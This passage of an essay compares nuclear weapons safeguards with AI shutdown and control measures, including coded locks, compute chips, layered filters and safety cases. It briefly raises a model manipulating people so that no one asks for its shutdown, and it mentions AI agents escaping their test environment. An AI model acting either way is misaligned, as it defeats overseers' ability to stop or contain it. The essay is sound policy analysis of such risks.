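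Developers also have to decide how much performance to give up for a system that is easier to stop. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and thinks it is high for the proposed technical solutions. If clear instructions and a way to verify them are enough, the loss may not be justified. That view is reasonable for most models doing ordinary tasks today, but current tests cannot establish it for more capable ones. Biyani and colleagues point out that they measured only how models responded after receiving a shutdown request. A system that manipulated people into never making the request would have received a perfect score.

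## What scholars and AI researchers take from nuclear weapons

Research on AI shutdown draws mostly on decision theory and experiments with models. Scholars of AI governance draw much more on nuclear history, but usually on treaties, power stations and rivalry between states. Few have looked closely at how crews and engineers kept bombs from exploding by accident.

### What the comparisons cover

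At Uppsala University in Sweden, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They deal with four problems:

| Problem | Nuclear precedent | A lesson that some scholars draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so safety research should not wait until powerful AI is about to arrive |
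| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control treaties | Software is hard to inspect, so agreements may have to focus on chips |
| Domestic safety | Mainly civilian nuclear power | Developers should show that risks are below a set limit |

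Works on domestic AI safety also cover aviation, medicines and finance. Some borrow from nuclear liability law, which often holds a plant's operator liable for accidents and requires it to carry insurance. Others recommend that AI developers decide in advance which accidents and near misses they will report.

Few works compare AI with the arming of weapons in detail, and Hatz describes none that compares the stages of arming a bomb with those of releasing a model. The closest is Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. It considers whether the coded locks on nuclear weapons could have an AI counterpart.

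Scholars and AI researchers probably draw more on civil nuclear regulation than on weapons safety partly because regulators publish their rules, while much of the history of weapons safety stayed secret for decades. A nuclear regulator is also a more obvious model than a bomber crew for governments considering an AI regulator. Even *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article that proposes a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear launch as AI enters command systems, draws on civil nuclear regulation, although Walske had set limits for accidental explosions of the weapons themselves in 1968.

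### A coded lock for AI

AI researchers seem to borrow the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons, more readily than any other part of weapons safety. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared its coded locks with the Soviet Union, and they hope it can share AI safety technology with China.

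Ding's study, as Hatz summarises it, suggests that some safety technologies will be harder to share than others. Countries can share a simple safety idea at little risk. Sharing more complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. If an AI company showed a rival exactly how its filters work, for example, the rival might also learn how to get past them.

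*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. It cites permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent, but calls the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

The nuclear precedent only partly fits the proposed chips. The paper describes the nuclear locks as a way to require several authorised people, but Kennedy mainly wanted troops to wait for permission from higher command. His locks kept the decision in one place, while the chips would divide it among several parties. If a training run needed signatures from three governments, any one of them could block it. This would make dangerous runs less likely, but it would also make useful ones less likely, which is the same trade-off as in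 the always/never problem. The chips would also not restrict models that developers had already trained.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the same idea and warns that governments could misuse control over chips to monitor legitimate research, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing power for political reasons. It proposes recording every licence and enforcement action in logs that independent auditors can check. This was less of a problem for Kennedy because the weapons he locked already belonged to the American government.

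### Layers of defence

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) use Goldsboro, where a single switch kept a hydrogen bomb from exploding, as the opening example in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argue from it against relying on one safeguard, or even a handful. They cite Sandia's later approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, as one form of layered defence, alongside those used in aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity.

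In their view, layers suit systems that are complex, costly when they fail, and exposed to events that people cannot predict well. Frontier AI has all of these features. They take three general principles from nuclear power:

- **Independence** means that one event should not defeat several layers. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries together.
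- **Diversity** means using different designs, in case one has a flaw that nobody has found.
- **Redundancy** means keeping backups.

Ee and colleagues advise against copying the nuclear industry's specific measures. Operators can make a reactor safe by shutting it down, its accidents follow a fairly small number of patterns, and engineers can estimate how often hardware will break. Software failures come from flaws in the system as a whole, so a second copy of a faulty program is a poor backup. Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a model because its practitioners also face fast-changing systems and opponents who search for weak points. For the highest-stakes AI systems, they still suggest looking at the safeguards on nuclear weapons.

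Weapons history also suggests that organisations can adopt burdensome safeguards while they compete. During the Cold War, the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons although all four armed services objected and the locks could delay a weapon's use. Individuals also made a difference, as Stevens and Wagner did over the Pershing II exercises. These examples weaken the argument that competition leaves AI companies no room for such safeguards.

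The same history is less encouraging about how quickly safeguards spread. Sandia's new protections took decades to spread through the stockpile, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Scholars also have only one nuclear age to study, as Hatz notes, so they cannot easily tell how much of its safety record came from good engineering and how much from luck.

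### Reasons for caution

In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report of the meeting, calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants pointed out that governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies lead AI research. They also thought people understand the effects of a nuclear explosion fairly well, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life.

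Staged activation is harder for a government to require when a private company owns the system. Parsons and Farrell worked for the government that owned Little Boy, so their superiors could have ordered them to change the procedure. A government that wants a company to keep a safeguard on its model needs a law, a contract or a threat, and it may have to deal with many companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

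Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote an essay for the meeting on what AI thinkers should and should not learn from the bomb. Panda objects to treating computing power as equivalent to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Inspectors can use physics to work out, mostly in advance, how much fissile material is enough to matter. Nobody can name a comparable amount of computing power, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing power is therefore a much cruder guide to danger than an inspector's figure for plutonium.

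Physicists could calculate a great deal about a chain reaction before anyone built a bomb, and the United States used Little Boy without first testing a complete bomb of that design. AI researchers rely much more on trial and error, training a model and then finding out what it can do. Even after testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not say whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

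Panda adds that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that shows everyone at once what has changed. It may spread gradually, as electricity did. Even a dramatic breakthrough could go unrecognised for a while. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about their cause, and well afterwards Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviets had the bomb.

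This matters more for treaties than for safety rules. Walske's limits came 23 years after Hiroshima but less than two months after the crash at Thule. Similarly, the Hugging Face intrusion moved politicians in Washington and California even though it killed nobody. Engineers and lawmakers can learn from smaller accidents, as long as the people involved report them.

Despite these doubts, Panda thinks AI developers should learn from the organisations that handled nuclear weapons. Many of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War came from misunderstanding, poor communication and bad incentives. Poor communication also nearly left the Enola Gay without its propellant charge, and at OpenAI it kept the warning signs in May from the leaders who dealt with the crash in July.

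### Whether principles transfer without mechanisms

Scholars and AI researchers disagree about whether the safety principle behind the Hiroshima bomb's green plugs is still useful for language models without the physical device that made it work.

Hatz argues that AI and nuclear weapons need not be closely similar for the comparison to be useful. It gives people a vocabulary for describing a problem, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious policies easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a similar point about an international agency for AI, calling the value of the nuclear analogy "functional and institutional, not literal".

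A sceptic might argue that some safety principles depend on the device they protect. Sandia's engineers could rely on a weak link because they knew that a fire would destroy it before the strong link gave way. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of the order in which their safeguards will fail. If they call three filters "layers of defence" without that knowledge, they may become overconfident. Klyman and Piliero prefer to borrow from agreements that restrain behaviour, such as the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limits what warships may do near each other but does not restrict the technology that makes such manoeuvres possible.

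The sceptic's warning is fair, but AI developers can test some of the principles directly, with far more trials than weapons engineers could have run by crashing bombers. Suppose a company tries 100,000 attacks on two filters, and each filter misses 1,000. If the filters fail independently, about 10 attacks should get past both (0.01 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10). If 500 do, the filters share a weakness, and the company should replace one of them with a different design.

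The result holds only for the kinds of attack the company tried, and a new technique could still defeat both filters. Independence is therefore worth borrowing, but developers must keep checking that their safeguards are independent and cannot assume so just because they have installed several. Fail-safe design is harder to apply to AI because its users first have to agree on which state is harmless.

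### Whether a safety case needs a theory of failure

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and the nuclear arms race but want AI to meet nuclear-era safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that AI supports decisions or automates work and is not itself a weapon. They fear that talk of an arms race with China gives companies and governments an excuse to lower their standards.

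They trace those standards to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who, by their account, helped develop Little Boy. Starr believed that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which ones to accept. Walske's limits roughly followed this division, since a government official set them and the laboratories had to meet them. Frontier AI companies largely measure the risks of their own systems and also decide which ones to accept.

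Khlaaf and Myers West want developers to produce a traditional safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined setting. Its writers start with a limit on risk, work out how faults could lead to failures, and show that the safeguards keep the risk below the limit. They argue that AI companies use the term much more loosely, leaving words such as "catastrophe" undefined, setting no numerical limits and judging models in general. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements.

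Engineers often state the limit as a safety integrity level, which gives the chance that a safeguard will fail when needed. The last column below applies the 3/*n* rule used for weapon parts, again with 95 per cent confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Failure-free tests needed to show that a safeguard reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
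| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Walske's limit for a whole weapon in an accident, one in a million, is ten times stricter than the lowest figure in the table. An AI company can run 30,000 tests of a filter far more easily than a laboratory can test 30,000 warheads. But the calculation holds only if the tests resemble what the filter will face in use, and attackers will try things the testers did not. A theory of how the system fails is valuable because it covers untested conditions.

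Supporters of safety cases for AI can answer that Sandia's engineers had no complete theory either, so they built parts whose failure they could predict. AI developers could similarly base their safety cases on the controls around the model. In Utah, the short list of acne treatments limits the harm the prescribing system can do, even if nobody understands why it picked the wrong treatment.

Participants in the Washington meeting favoured a similar approach, which the Federation of American Scientists sums up as specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risks. The federation also suggests barriers against "function creep". These would extend staged activation to a whole institution. A tool that an agency adopted for maintenance, for instance, could not move into more dangerous work without new tests and permission.

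This answer works for narrow uses, where something that engineers understand limits the possible outcomes. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model that acts on the internet, because nobody can list everything the model might do. Its surroundings may also fail to contain it, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. For such models, Khlaaf and Myers West are right that present methods fall short of a traditional safety case. A regulator who insisted on one would have to restrict the most capable models to stated uses or bar their public release.
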